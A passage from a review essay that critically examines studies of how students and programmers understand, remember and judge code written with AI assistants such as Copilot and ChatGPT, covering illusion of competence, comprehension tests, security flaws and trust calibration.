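- Mislead: the tool leads the student down a wrong path.
- Progression: the student has fallen behind in the course, but false confidence keeps them from noticing.

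One student made the same mistake as Wayne and started writing a program about even and odd numbers. After the student created variables for counting each kind, Copilot quickly built on the mistake by suggesting most of a solution to the wrong problem, and the student accepted it. The student reread the instructions several times before noticing the mistake.

One student, P7, shows how someone could finish without understanding the solution. P7 read the instructions carefully, was overwhelmed by a long suggestion from Copilot, and opened ChatGPT instead. "I use ChatGPT more like a personal tutor than an answer solver," P7 said, and asked it for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT gave six steps followed by a complete program. P7 read the first step, scrolled down to the code and copied it, planning to work out what it meant.

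The program counted the positive and negative numbers but didn't report which there were more of. It also used a loop that runs until a command inside it stops it, and P7 asked the researcher, "How does a loop stop?" P7 tried to remove the unfamiliar parts, which caused a string of errors, and then put the parts back. P7 asked ChatGPT again, got a better version and copied that too. The output still lacked a line break, so P7 asked ChatGPT about it. The fix involved `cout`, the C++ command for printing. "That's all I forgot," P7 said. The program then passed every test, after 28 minutes.

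Another student, P19, took five minutes. P19 first named three variables `num`, `pos` and `neg`, which was enough for Copilot to suggest the right loop. P19 read the loop, checked it against the instructions and accepted it. P19 also read and accepted Copilot's code for reporting the result, then adjusted the wording of the output. Both students submitted code that an AI tool had largely written, but P19 seems to have known what the program needed before Copilot suggested it, while P7 was still asking how loops work.

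### Who accepted more suggestions?

The two groups differed in their average time and in how often they accepted Copilot's suggestions:

| | Ten who struggled | Eleven who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 23 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Average share of suggestions accepted | 34.1% | 24.5% |
| Range | 17–53% | 10–33% |

Three students account for almost all of the apparent difference in reliance on Copilot between students who struggled and those who didn't. Prather and colleagues list each student's acceptance rate, and these average 32.5 per cent for the students who struggled and 25.1 per cent for the others, slightly different from the reported averages. Three of the struggling students accepted roughly half of Copilot's suggestions. The other seven averaged 25.1 per cent, the same as the students who didn't struggle.

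Acceptance rates also leave out anything a student copied from ChatGPT. P7 accepted 17 per cent of Copilot's suggestions, and P19 accepted 33 per cent. By this rate alone, P19 would appear to have relied on AI about twice as much as P7.

Students with lower course grades tended to have more difficulties. The correlation with grades was −0.50 for the new difficulties and −0.48 for the old ones. These are rough estimates because there were only 21 students, and the true value for the new difficulties could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8. Students who took longer also tended to have more difficulties in total (a correlation of 0.69). This is unsurprising, because difficulties take up time and longer sessions give observers more chances to see them.

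### Did the students think they understood more than they did?

Prather and colleagues conclude that most of the ten students who struggled had an "illusion of competence", meaning they thought they understood more than they did. The evidence for this is weak for the group as a whole, though it may well be true of P7, who asked for help throughout and still described the last problem as the only thing they had forgotten.

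The researchers asked students in interviews how helpful the tools had been, and inferred the illusion by comparing the answers with what they had seen the students do. The students did not predict a score, rate their understanding of the finished program, say whether they could write it again alone, or take a test without the tools, so we cannot calculate a bias from this study.

Of the eight difficulties, Progression comes closest to an illusion of competence. The written descriptions and the summary table in the 2024 paper differ on which students had it, but by either count only three or four did. Location and Achievement also involve false confidence, but only about the student's progress during the task.

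Many of the contradictions are about how much the tool had helped. One student said that ChatGPT had helped to "validate" their own problem-solving, when it had given them the solution. Even one student who did well said of Copilot, "I didn't use it, I try not to," after typing out some of its suggestions character by character, though that student may have been planning to write the same thing anyway. Mistakes like these are a good reason to distrust surveys of how much students use AI, but they don't show whether students know how much they understand.

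Only a few of the struggling students' remarks were about their own ability. One student thought they could eventually have solved the problem without Copilot. That may be true, since about two-thirds of the students in 2017 solved it without AI. Another had finished by pasting in ChatGPT's code but had no illusion of competence, saying, "I really don't understand code at all."

The study included one numerical measure of self-belief, a questionnaire that students filled in a week after the session. It measured self-efficacy, meaning their belief that they could succeed in the course. Students with higher grades tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. Students who had more difficulties in the lab also made more negative remarks about themselves while they worked, and one said, "I am a failure." Weaker students apparently had some idea that they were weaker. They may still have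 overestimated themselves, but the questionnaire can't show whether they did. The self-ratings in the tic-tac-toe experiment had the same limitation.

### Students who would once have failed

The striking contrast with 2017 does not isolate the effect of AI, because the 2024 study had no group working without it. The comparison is between two small classes taught years apart, each by a researcher.

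Six of the 2017 students who failed could not remember the standard lines that a C++ program needs to run. Students in earlier semesters had been able to copy these lines from their old programs, and their average scores on the same problem were between 84 and 90 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the 2017 study. Copilot or ChatGPT can supply the lines in seconds, so part of the improvement in 2024 may have had little to do with solving the problem itself.

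Nine of the ten students who struggled in 2024 finished the problem with AI. From watching them, the researchers believe these students would not have finished without it. This is more convincing for P7 than for the student who confused the problem with even and odd numbers, because that student needed only three minutes after noticing the mistake, and Wayne had recovered from the same mistake without AI.

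Prather and colleagues also emphasise that all 11 students who failed in the first study realised they could not solve the problem. This took little self-knowledge, because their time had run out and their programs did not work. According to Prather's dissertation, several of them had felt close to a solution when they were far from one. One student who was still stuck on the first test said, "I feel like I'm close." So some students in the first study also had false confidence, at least while they were working.

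The important difference is how the sessions ended. In 2017, a student who was lost ran out of time and left without a working program. Even if they had felt close to finishing, they now had a good reason to review loops, and their instructor could see that they needed help. In 2024, P7's program passed all the same tests as P19's, so the result gave neither P7 nor the instructor any sign of a problem.

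This argument does not depend on what P7 believed. AI tools can remove a failure that used to show students they were lost, and that would be a loss even if every student's confidence were accurate at the time. The Munich course shows how useful such failures can be. Its students were most overconfident about function tests, about half of which failed. When students requested a second function test on the same assignment, the pass rate rose from 6 to 56 per cent, so many of them had evidently found and fixed a fault after the first.

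Students who finish with AI still have other warning signs. P7 spent nearly half an hour confused and had to ask how a loop stops, and a student could reasonably conclude from this that they needed to revise. But noticing this takes more self-awareness than noticing a failed test. If they miss it, the next clear sign may be an exam without AI. Prather and colleagues cite a large course that used AI tools from the start. Its instructors had the impression that, in exams, students were worse than usual at writing code but about as good at reading it.

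*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of AI in programming education, uses the 2024 study mainly to argue that completing a task is weak evidence of lasting competence. The two lab studies support that claim much better than they support the claim that many beginners overestimate how much they understand.

### What later studies add

The stronger claim has still been influential. In *Beyond the Benefits*, Bernstein, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 224 papers that discuss harms from generative AI in university computing courses, using searches up to July 2025. Harms to metacognition were the second most common category, after direct harms to learning and problem-solving. The reviewers describe the illusion of competence as perhaps one of the most concerning harms. Their source for this is the 2024 lab study of 21 students, which one of the reviewers co-wrote.

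Bernstein and colleagues counted surveys and interviews as measurement, but still found that many papers suggested harms without measuring them. Their review also can't show how common the harms are, because it includes only papers that discuss them. They contrast it with an earlier review of 71 studies, each of which tried out a particular AI tool or teaching method. In that review, 46 studies reported positive outcomes and only five reported negative ones. Researchers may be inclined to see the good in their own tools, so the actual balance of good and bad outcomes is probably somewhere between what the two reviews suggest.

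Some papers in the review suggest that P7's way of working is common. Scholl and colleagues examined 213 chat logs from an introductory course. In sessions of up to five prompts, 81 per cent of the prompts asked directly for a solution, compared with 41 per cent in sessions of 12 or more. The researchers also reported that students could not tell whether they had understood an answer or were just repeating it. If the students said this themselves, they were unsure of their understanding, not overconfident about it.

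More recent studies have begun to compare students' confidence with test results, with mixed findings. In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025), students rated their confidence in using AI to help them learn and were tested on how well they could do it. Before training, their ratings were not reliably related to their scores. The researchers see this as support for an illusion of competence, but the missing correlation shows only that the ratings did not reliably distinguish stronger students from weaker ones, which can happen without overconfidence.

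*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from an introductory course that taught students to write better prompts for learning. Among 431 students, those who gained more confidence also tended to gain more skill, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of learning support in a second programming course and found the result most like a classic illusion. Generative AI raised students' confidence in their learning more than one of the alternatives did, yet it led to the worst quiz results of the three. After trying all three, however, students on average preferred that alternative for most aspects of the task.

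## Do students know how well they understand code they did not write?

Prather and colleagues watched a beginner hand in a working program built around a pasted loop that the beginner did not understand. One case doesn't show how common this is, or whether such students usually know that they don't understand their code. Other researchers have tested groups of students on code the students produced with AI help, but most did not ask them to estimate their own scores. Their results are therefore better evidence of lost understanding than of students misjudging how much they understand.

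### More working code, no more understanding

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to a sports web application of about 3,800 lines that they had never seen. Programmers normally have to understand at least some of the existing code before they can change it. Each student spent up to 30 minutes adding one feature without Copilot, then up to 30 minutes adding a similar one with it. Thirteen automatic tests checked each feature.

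After each half, the students answered eight questions about the code, worth 15 points. Some were about which files a change would involve or where to look for the cause of a bug, and others were about how the application would behave without a particular block of code.

| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (of 13) | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Time on the first part of the feature | 21 minutes | 11 minutes |
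| Comprehension score | 52% | 48% |

The small fall in comprehension could easily be chance (p = 0.59). Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. The sample was also too small to rule out a real change of a point or two in either direction. The result is therefore poor evidence that Copilot harmed understanding. Students did produce much more working code with Copilot, but with no visible gain in understanding.

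Everyone worked without Copilot first, so that the researchers could see how students programmed before the tool had influenced them. By the second half, the students had already spent half an hour working in the code and knew what kind of questions to expect, both of which should have raised their second comprehension score. Qiao and colleagues reasonably argue that this makes the lack of improvement more meaningful, although the students may also have been tired by then.

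The fixed order is a bigger problem for the other result. Students must have spent some of those 21 minutes finding their way around an unfamiliar program, which they didn't have to do again. Copilot therefore probably explains most, but not all, of the extra tests.

Among 15 students using Copilot, the number of tests passed was a poor guide to comprehension. The correlation was −0.29, which is indistinguishable from no relationship in a group that small. *Explain Your Code* (2026) reports a similar result from a much larger group. An AI examiner questioned 247 students about their own programs, which they could write with AI help, and their scores were unrelated to the quality of their code. If nearly all the programs were good, quality may have varied too little for a relationship to show. Still, the tic-tac-toe experiment also suggests that the quality of students' code is a poor guide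 to how well they understand it.

Qiao and colleagues also looked at whether Copilot might help with some kinds of understanding and hurt others. Students whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to get worse at predicting what would happen if someone removed a piece of code (a correlation of −0.57) and better at saying where a change belonged (0.50). Neither correlation was significant after the researchers allowed for having checked five kinds of question, which makes a strong correlation more likely to appear by chance. The pattern is still plausible, since a student has to tell Copilot what to change but can leave the details to it.

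Many of the students seem to have noticed that they were not learning much about the program. Ten of the 15 said Copilot had not helped them understand it. One student, who passed eight tests but scored 4.5 out of 15 on comprehension, said they had not "fully comprehend[ed]" the code they were adding. Another passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension, and said Copilot had helped their understanding "just a little bit, not much."

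As a group, the ten were about right, since average comprehension was no better with Copilot. But they were judging the tool's effect, after answering both sets of questions. A student could correctly say that Copilot hadn't helped and still overestimate their own score. Qiao and colleagues did not report predicted or estimated scores, so we can't calculate how far students over- or underestimated themselves. Their study shows neither a clear loss of understanding nor miscalibration.

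### Students who kept going back to the code

The same 15 students differed widely in how much they understood after using Copilot. To find out why, Qiao and colleagues went through videos of the sessions and recorded what each student was doing from moment to moment. They then compared the eight students who scored highest on comprehension with the other seven.

The higher scorers each looked over the code about 11 times right after adding to it, compared with about twice for the lower scorers. Adding code here includes pasting it or accepting a suggestion. The higher scorers were busier in general, but that explains only part of the difference. After adding code, they looked it over as their next step 41 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the lower scorers.

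Qiao and colleagues do not conclude that rechecking code improves understanding, because students who already understand more may be more inclined to check. Rechecking could also result from good monitoring, since a student who notices that they aren't sure what a function does has a reason to go back and read it. Confidence ratings during the task would have helped to separate these explanations, but only an experiment that assigned some students to recheck their code could show that rechecking improves understanding.

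The lower scorers spent 24 per cent of their time looking at Copilot's responses, compared with 8 per cent for the higher scorers. So an instructor should not assume that a student who had a long conversation with an AI tool understood it. The student may wrongly assume this too, because reading explanations feels like learning.

### What stays in memory

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found clearer evidence of a loss, although they mainly measured memory. They gave computer science undergraduates, most of them near the start of their degree, 30 minutes to solve three short C programming problems. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off.

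The students took a quiz of ten open questions straight afterwards, without their code in front of them. It covered general programming concepts and details of the solutions. They took the same quiz again 48 hours later. Three markers scored every answer without knowing which tool the student had used.

| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
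| Quiz after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Accurately recalled a line after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |

The gap in quiz scores was already there at the end of the session and barely changed over the next two days. The ChatGPT users must therefore have learned less during the session, rather than forgotten faster afterwards.

Seven of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall any part of a line of code they had submitted minutes earlier, and two days later 12 could not. Only one Google user failed to recall anything at either point. These figures come from a single quiz question, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

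A student who cannot recall a line of code might still explain it well on seeing it again, though, and programmers can nearly always look at their code. People also tend to remember what they produce better than what they read, so someone who typed a loop has an advantage in recalling it over someone who pasted it. The full quiz is better evidence of understanding because it included concepts, but a better test would ask students to predict what a change to their program would do.

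The ChatGPT users also spent less time on the problems, about 16 minutes on average compared with 24. Three of them finished the last and hardest problem in under a minute. They may have learned less because they spent less time, and Bergh and Vassar point out that their experiment cannot separate this effect from that of using ChatGPT itself. The distinction may not matter much to an instructor, since finishing sooner is one of the main reasons students use the tool.

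Other studies have found smaller losses or none. In an early experiment with younger learners, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, found that beginners worked faster and better with an AI code generator and were no worse at programming afterwards without it. They also did no worse at changing code by hand. Bergh and Vassar cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Alanazi and colleagues in which AI help made students faster and raised their task scores but gave them no significant advantage in learning. That is a missing benefit, which is less worrying than a loss. (Shen and Tamkin did find a loss among programmers who were learning a new library.)

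### A Copilot or a classmate

*Fast and Forgettable* (Gardella, Prather and colleagues, 2026) compared working with Copilot to working with a human partner, in a study of 22 students with novice or intermediate Python skills. Each student spent 20 minutes on four problems with another student and 20 minutes on four similar problems with Copilot, and the order varied between students. About a week later, they all tried both sets again alone.

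The scores ran from 0 to 100 and combined the number of problems solved with the time left over:

| | Learned with a partner | Learned with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 74 | 88 |
| Alone, a week later | 72 | 67 |
| Change | −3 | −22 |

Scores fell 19 points more on the problems that students had first solved with Copilot, but this is weak evidence that what they learned with Copilot was easier to forget, as the paper's title suggests. Of those 19 points, 14 come from the higher score in the first session, when Copilot was doing part of the work. That part of the score didn't measure what the students knew, so they could not forget it. The retest is a fairer comparison, and there the gap was only five points in the partner's favour. This gap could well be due to chance, since the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 17 points in the partner's favour to 7 points in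 Copilot's favour.

The conditions also favored Copilot. The researchers told the students to balance speed with understanding, led them to think a bonus depended on both, and warned them about a later test. They told students who finished early to study their solutions, and Copilot users had more time left for this. Bergh and Vassar's students knew there would be a follow-up, but no bonus depended on it. This may be one reason the ChatGPT users in that experiment remembered so much less, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

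A human partner can also do most of the work. In half the cases, the student was the weaker member of the pair and may have just watched the other type. So the experiment shows no clear loss of learning compared with working in a pair, but it does not show how either method compares with working alone.

### Taking credit for the tool's work

If students mistake the tool's ability for their own, they should rate themselves more highly when it helps them get a better result. To check this, Gardella and colleagues asked students to grade their own performance after each session. The average grade was an A− with a human partner and very slightly lower with Copilot, although the team's score was 14 points higher with Copilot.

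The students seem to have left Copilot's contribution out of their grades, which fits the discounting prediction. One wrote that they and their human partner had compared strategies before choosing one, but with Copilot, "I just copy-and-pasted the PDF".

Gardella and colleagues note that the later retest scores matched the self-grades more closely than they matched the original team scores. They suggest that when AI has inflated a score, students' own judgments may reflect their learning better. The averages support this, since neither the self-grades nor the retest scores differed reliably between working with Copilot and working with a partner. But the students graded their part in the work, not how much they had learned. A student could give themselves a modest grade for pasting a question into Copilot and still expect to do well alone the following week.

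We also cannot tell whether an A− was too generous, because no rule converts scores on the researchers' scale into letter grades. A student who solved all four problems just before time ran out, for example, would score 80.

The students in the ChatGPT experiment were also willing to credit the tool. On average, ChatGPT users called 45 per cent of the submitted code their own, while Google users claimed 81 per cent. Only two of the 29 ChatGPT users said they were the sole author, compared with half of the Google users. Eleven of the ChatGPT users would have named ChatGPT as the main author or an equal one.

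Bergh and Vassar noticed that 15 of the ChatGPT users had pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer. The other 14 had written the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check it or find errors. If the first group had claimed none of the code and the second all of it, average ownership would have been 48 per cent, close to the actual figure. This check is rough because the researchers did not report ownership separately for the two groups, and other combinations could produce a similar average. But it provides no evidence that the students were claiming ChatGPT's work on a large scale.

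Fourteen students wrote their own code, and 14 accurately recalled a line of their code straight afterwards, but these may not be the same students. If they mostly are, the poorer recall came from pasting answers rather than from having ChatGPT available.

A low ownership rating does not show that a student knows how little they understand. People can understand code they had no part in writing, such as a textbook example, and a student who gives ChatGPT full credit may believe that they followed every line. Bergh and Vassar warn that high marks can leave students "lulled into an illusion of learning". That could be true, but they did not measure it. They do not list self-rated understanding among their measures, and the ownership ratings are slight evidence against such an illusion.

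### Is effort a useful warning?

Students who know that they barely had to think might suspect that they learned little. Bergh and Vassar asked students to rate their mental effort after each problem, on a scale from 1 to 9. Both groups started at about 2.9. Both agreed that the problems became harder, but by the third problem the Google users' ratings had risen to 5.2 and the ChatGPT users' only to 4.0. The ChatGPT users could therefore tell that their effort had not risen as much as the difficulty.

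They could have taken this as a sign that ChatGPT was doing the thinking, or as a sign that they were learning well. People in Simon and Bjork's keystroke experiment mistakenly drew the second conclusion.

Feelings of effort may not be very accurate either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered questions about code with and without AI help while also responding to a signal. Slow responses suggest that someone has little attention to spare. Responses were 11 per cent slower with AI help, but people did not rate the work as significantly more demanding or difficult, and they understood the code no better. The paper concludes that they failed to notice the extra load. The lack of a significant difference in ratings is weak evidence that nobody noticed, but the ratings were evidently an imprecise measure of load.

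AI help was also associated with less reported effort in one of these results and more measured effort in the other. The tasks may explain the difference, since someone writing a program can let the tool write it, while someone answering questions about code must read the tool's explanation as well as the code.

### One correlation, two opposite readings

The data in *New Kid in the Classroom* (Rojas-Galeano, 2025) cannot show an illusion of competence, although the study has gained a reputation for showing one. Rojas-Galeano gave 20 students on an introductory Java course in Bogotá a two-part exam. They first had 90 minutes to build a program for managing a cinema's listings, using any AI assistant they liked. A week later, they had 30 minutes to extend the program without AI, for example by listing every event shorter than 90 minutes. In the next session, they filled in an anonymous survey.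 The study examined how the students had experienced the exam and did not analyse their marks.

*The Vibe-Check Protocol* (Aiersilan, 2026), which proposes a way to measure what students learn when AI writes their code, cites this study as evidence of an "illusion of competence". Aiersilan writes that students who had felt confident with AI performed significantly worse without it, but the study contains no performance scores that could show this.

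Aiersilan also takes a correlation of 0.58 between two survey answers to mean that the students who struggled most "also recognized their dependency". This seems to conflict with the first claim, because students who recognise that they depend on AI are not under an illusion about it. Both could be true if the students were overconfident before the second part and became less so because of it, but the correlation does not show that either happened.

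The two questions, translated from Spanish and shortened, were these:

| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Were you able to solve the second exercise, without AI? | Not at all | Completely |
| Was the second part easier than the first? | Not at all | Completely |

Higher answers are more favorable on both scales, so the positive correlation means that students who said they had solved the second exercise also tended to find that part easier than the first. People would probably answer similarly about any exam.

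Aiersilan describes the second question as measuring "perceived difficulty", which reverses the scale. If that were right, the correlation would mean that the students who coped best found the exercise hardest. The first question, in the original Spanish, asks whether the student managed to solve that particular exercise. Its English label, "Able to solve without AI", is easy to misread as a general belief about one's own ability.

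Differences between the students' exercises could explain at least part of the correlation. Some students may only have had to empty the list of films, while others had to make it possible to restore the list after emptying it. Students with an easy exercise would be more likely to solve it and to call it easy, whether or not they depended on AI.

Rojas-Galeano draws a more cautious conclusion, that the students showed "a possible overestimation of their own skills". Some of the supporting claims are still stronger than the survey answers support. Rojas-Galeano reports that confidence dropped significantly when students worked without AI, but in the paper's own counts, seven students expressed high confidence in using the generated code and seven expressed high confidence in working alone. The number with low confidence rose from two to six, but these counts come from different questions,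 and the students answered both after the unaided part, when they already knew how it had gone.

The paper also contrasts students who called the second part "moderately" difficult with instructors who saw them struggle. But the students were asked how much *easier* it was than the first part, so a student who answered "moderately" was comparing a short exercise with a 90-minute one and might have found both hard.

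The students' descriptions of their own AI use are a better sign of misjudgement. *Between Tool and Trouble* (Rojas-Galeano, Tejada and Marmolejo-Ramos, 2025) describes what appears to be the same exam. The students rated their use of AI as moderate, while the instructors saw them relying on it widely. If the instructors were right, these students were less aware of the tool's contribution than those in the ChatGPT experiment seem to have been. But nobody logged how much each student used AI, and "moderate" may mean something different to a student whose classmates all use it constantly.

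A few students described an illusion of understanding in their own words. One said that "trying to create it on your own shows you didn't fully get it." The Spanish original uses the word *ilusión* for the earlier feeling of having understood. This student had been overconfident and found out by working alone. The account is believable, and three of the 20 students mentioned gaps of this kind in their grasp of basic concepts. The study has no marks and no predictions made before the second part, so it cannot show how many others had the same experience or never noticed their gaps.

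### How many studies made the comparison?

All four of the studies that asked students most about themselves collected some kind of self-judgement, but seldom the kind that could reveal miscalibration:

| Study | What students judged | What researchers scored | Lost understanding? | Miscalibration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Whether Copilot helped them understand | Comprehension | No clear loss | Not measured |
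| Bergh and Vassar | How much of the code was theirs, and their effort | Memory for the code and concepts | Yes, mainly in memory | Not measured |
| Gardella and colleagues | Their own part in the team's work | Team score and later retest | No clear loss | No sign that they took credit for Copilot's work |
| Rojas-Galeano | Whether they solved the exercise and how easy it was | Nothing | Not measured | Not measured |

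Of the four studies, only the one comparing Copilot with a human partner checked a self-rating against the same person's score, and that rating was about contribution. None compared a student's confidence in their understanding with the same student's score on a test of it. The tic-tac-toe experiment did, but not in a way that shows how far people over- or underestimated their understanding. Bergh and Vassar could have measured this with one more question, by asking each of their 55 students before the first quiz how many of the 20 points they expected to get.

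## Can users tell when generated code is wrong?

A student who can't explain a program may still be right that it works. Researchers can score people's confidence in the output more easily than their confidence in themselves, because they can run the code to check whether it works. Users have less information for judging the code, and a wrong program can look very much like a right one.

### What the usual checks miss

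Take the Java loop that counts how many days were warmer than the day before. Suppose the assistant had written its second line like this:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < temps.length - 2; i++) {
```

The loop now stops one place too early, so it never compares the last two days. The code looks almost identical to the correct version and still compiles. It also gives the right answer whenever the last day was no warmer than the day before, so a student could run several tests without seeing a failure. If the assistant explained that the loop "compares each day with the next", that would be true of every pair but the last.

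Better tests would catch this error, but the student may have asked the assistant to write the tests too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that AI-written tests can compile and pass but still catch fewer faults than human-written ones. If the assistant has misread the exercise, it can repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests, so that the incorrect code passes.

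Some errors don't show in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI models reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that ended in the wrong place, in every run. Other functions broke a convention of the field they were meant for. One always divided an insurance premium by 365 days when it should have used the actual number of days. Detection of these bugs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The reviewers were models, but a person who doesn't know the convention has the same problem.

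People who write code for research seem to rely mostly on the weaker checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* analysed 527 accounts of how people had checked AI output on a particular task. About 53 per cent described running the code, 3 per cent mentioned automated tests, and 2 per cent mentioned review by another person. Some people probably did more than they wrote down. People's confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported, so a high confidence rating is weak evidence of how carefully someone checked.

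### Security with an early assistant

Security flaws are especially hard to notice because an insecure program can do everything its user asks until somebody attacks it. The best-known experiment on whether users notice them, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers recruited 54 people and analysed the results of 47, after excluding those who failed a screening question or quit. Of these 47, two-thirds were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students and professionals. Thirty-three had been randomly assigned an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The analysis covers five tasks, because the researchers dropped a sixth that they had worded too vaguely.

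| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The group without the assistant was so small that 21 per cent of it is three people. Across all five tasks, after adjustment for people's backgrounds, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Some narrower comparisons were significant. On the database task, for instance, 36 per cent of assistant users left the database open to a well-known kind of attack, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The assistant probably did make people's code less secure, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's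 summary suggests.

Participants also rated how secure they thought their answers were. The assistant users gave higher average ratings than the people working alone on all five tasks, but their answers were less secure on four of them. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, by contrast, the students' ratings fell along with their understanding. Unless the two groups here used the scale differently, which random assignment makes unlikely, the assistant users were more overconfident than the others. As in the tic-tac-toe experiment, we can't subtract a rating from a success rate, so we don't know by how much.

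Some of the paper's sharper contrasts are based on very few people. On the message-signing task, assistant users with insecure answers rated their trust in the AI at 3.5 on average, while the only assistant user with a secure answer rated it at 1.0.

Insecure code can run without errors and pass a user's tests. The assistant gave one participant an insecure signing function that was also missing a line to load a library. The participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote tests to check that the function signed messages correctly, and submitted it when the tests passed. Another participant put off testing: "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

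These percentages are not a reliable guide to current tools. More recent figures vary widely depending on what researchers count. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45 per cent of generated samples failed security tests, and another that found a detectable weakness in about 12 per cent of AI-attributed files on GitHub. Neither figure measures what the users of that code believed about it.

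### Looking for errors directly

The most direct test is to show people incorrect code and see whether they notice. Kaufman did this in the experiment on AI-written assertions, with 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. The programmers accepted 74 per cent of the correct assertions and 51 per cent of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well.

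The hardest error to spot was in an assertion about a function that lists the numbers two lists have in common, without repeats. The assertion looked reasonable but failed if a shared number appeared twice in the first list. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. The pattern reversed for another function, where 82 per cent caught the incorrect assertion but only 18 per cent accepted the correct one.

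People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on confirming a suspicion. When ten other programmers thought aloud while doing the task, those who worked through a failing example had usually begun to suspect a fault already. Telling users to take longer wouldn't make them suspect a fault.

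Explanations didn't help either. Some assertions came with a comment in plain English, and even accurate comments did not reliably improve people's judgements. Comments that left out a condition did worse. With these, accuracy was 54 per cent, compared with 63 per cent when there was no comment, a difference that could be chance. Yet average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, which probably wasn't chance. An incomplete explanation made people surer without making them any better at the task. (These were single assertions from older models, and people may do better or worse with whole programs.)

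*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory C course. Whenever the AI model wrote correct code, the teaching platform tried to replace it with a version containing a small bug. Students were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, when the bug was planted than when the model's own code had failed. But the instructions included a warning to expect mistakes, and students could see from the results of hidden tests when the code was wrong. The study therefore shows that students can often repair a bug once they know it is there, which is easier than noticing it unprompted.

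In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) relied on students to notice flaws in AI output. Over ten weeks, 145 first-year software engineering students logged 962 exchanges with AI tools, much of it design work rather than conventional programming. They rated 82 per cent of the outputs perfect. That figure might be close to the truth or far too high, because the researchers compared students' confidence with the students' own verdicts and not with an independent check. Students also had a reason to rate generously, since anyone who reported a flaw had to describe what they had done about it.

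The students felt less confident in their evaluation when they thought an output had minor flaws than when they thought it was perfect. This could be sensible caution, but the same pattern would also appear if some students missed errors and felt sure because they had found nothing. When students reported a problem, they usually said the output didn't suit the project (74 per cent of cases). They reported outright errors much less often (17 per cent).

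### Trust after a class and after a project

Students disagree about how much to trust generated code. Of the 61 students surveyed in *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), 24 trusted it to work, 24 distrusted it and 13 were neutral. None chose "highly trust". We can't say which group was right without knowing how often the code they had in mind worked.

The same problem affects studies of how trust changes. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 students in an advanced course at UC San Diego, about half of whom had never used Copilot. In an 80-minute class, the instructor explained how such tools generate text, showed Copilot getting things right and wrong, and gave the students a small task. The students then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a Python program of about 23,500 lines.

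| Change in trust | During the class | During the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49% | 39% |
| No change | 34% | 24% |
| Decreased | 17% | 37% |

During the project, some students came to trust Copilot more and others came to trust it less. Among those whose trust rose, 57 per cent mentioned its correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54 per cent mentioned its incorrect code. Over a third of all the students said that Copilot needs a competent programmer, because they had to do part of the work by hand.

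Shah and colleagues conclude that trust rose on average, based on how far students agreed with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Students agreed significantly more that they could predict Copilot's behaviour, that they liked using it, and that its output was as good as a highly competent person's. Average agreement with the most direct statement, "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot", rose only slightly, from 2.96 to 3.08 after the class and 3.15 after the project, and neither change was significant.

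The study can't show whether anyone's trust became better calibrated, because the researchers did not report how often Copilot was right. Suppose one student's expectation of correct code rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and another's fell from 95 to 85. If Copilot was right 80 per cent of the time, both expectations became more accurate, although they moved in opposite directions. If it was right only 40 per cent of the time, the first student's expectation became less accurate, and the second's improved slightly but was still far too high. *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust*, a UC San Diego article about the study, nevertheless presents it as guidance on calibration.

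Copilot may also have been more accurate for some students than for others, since they wrote different prompts and gave it different parts of the work. Two students could then disagree about how accurate Copilot was and both be right about their own experience. To measure calibration, researchers would have to save the suggestions, ask students how likely each one was to work, and then test them.

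### The tool's account of its own work

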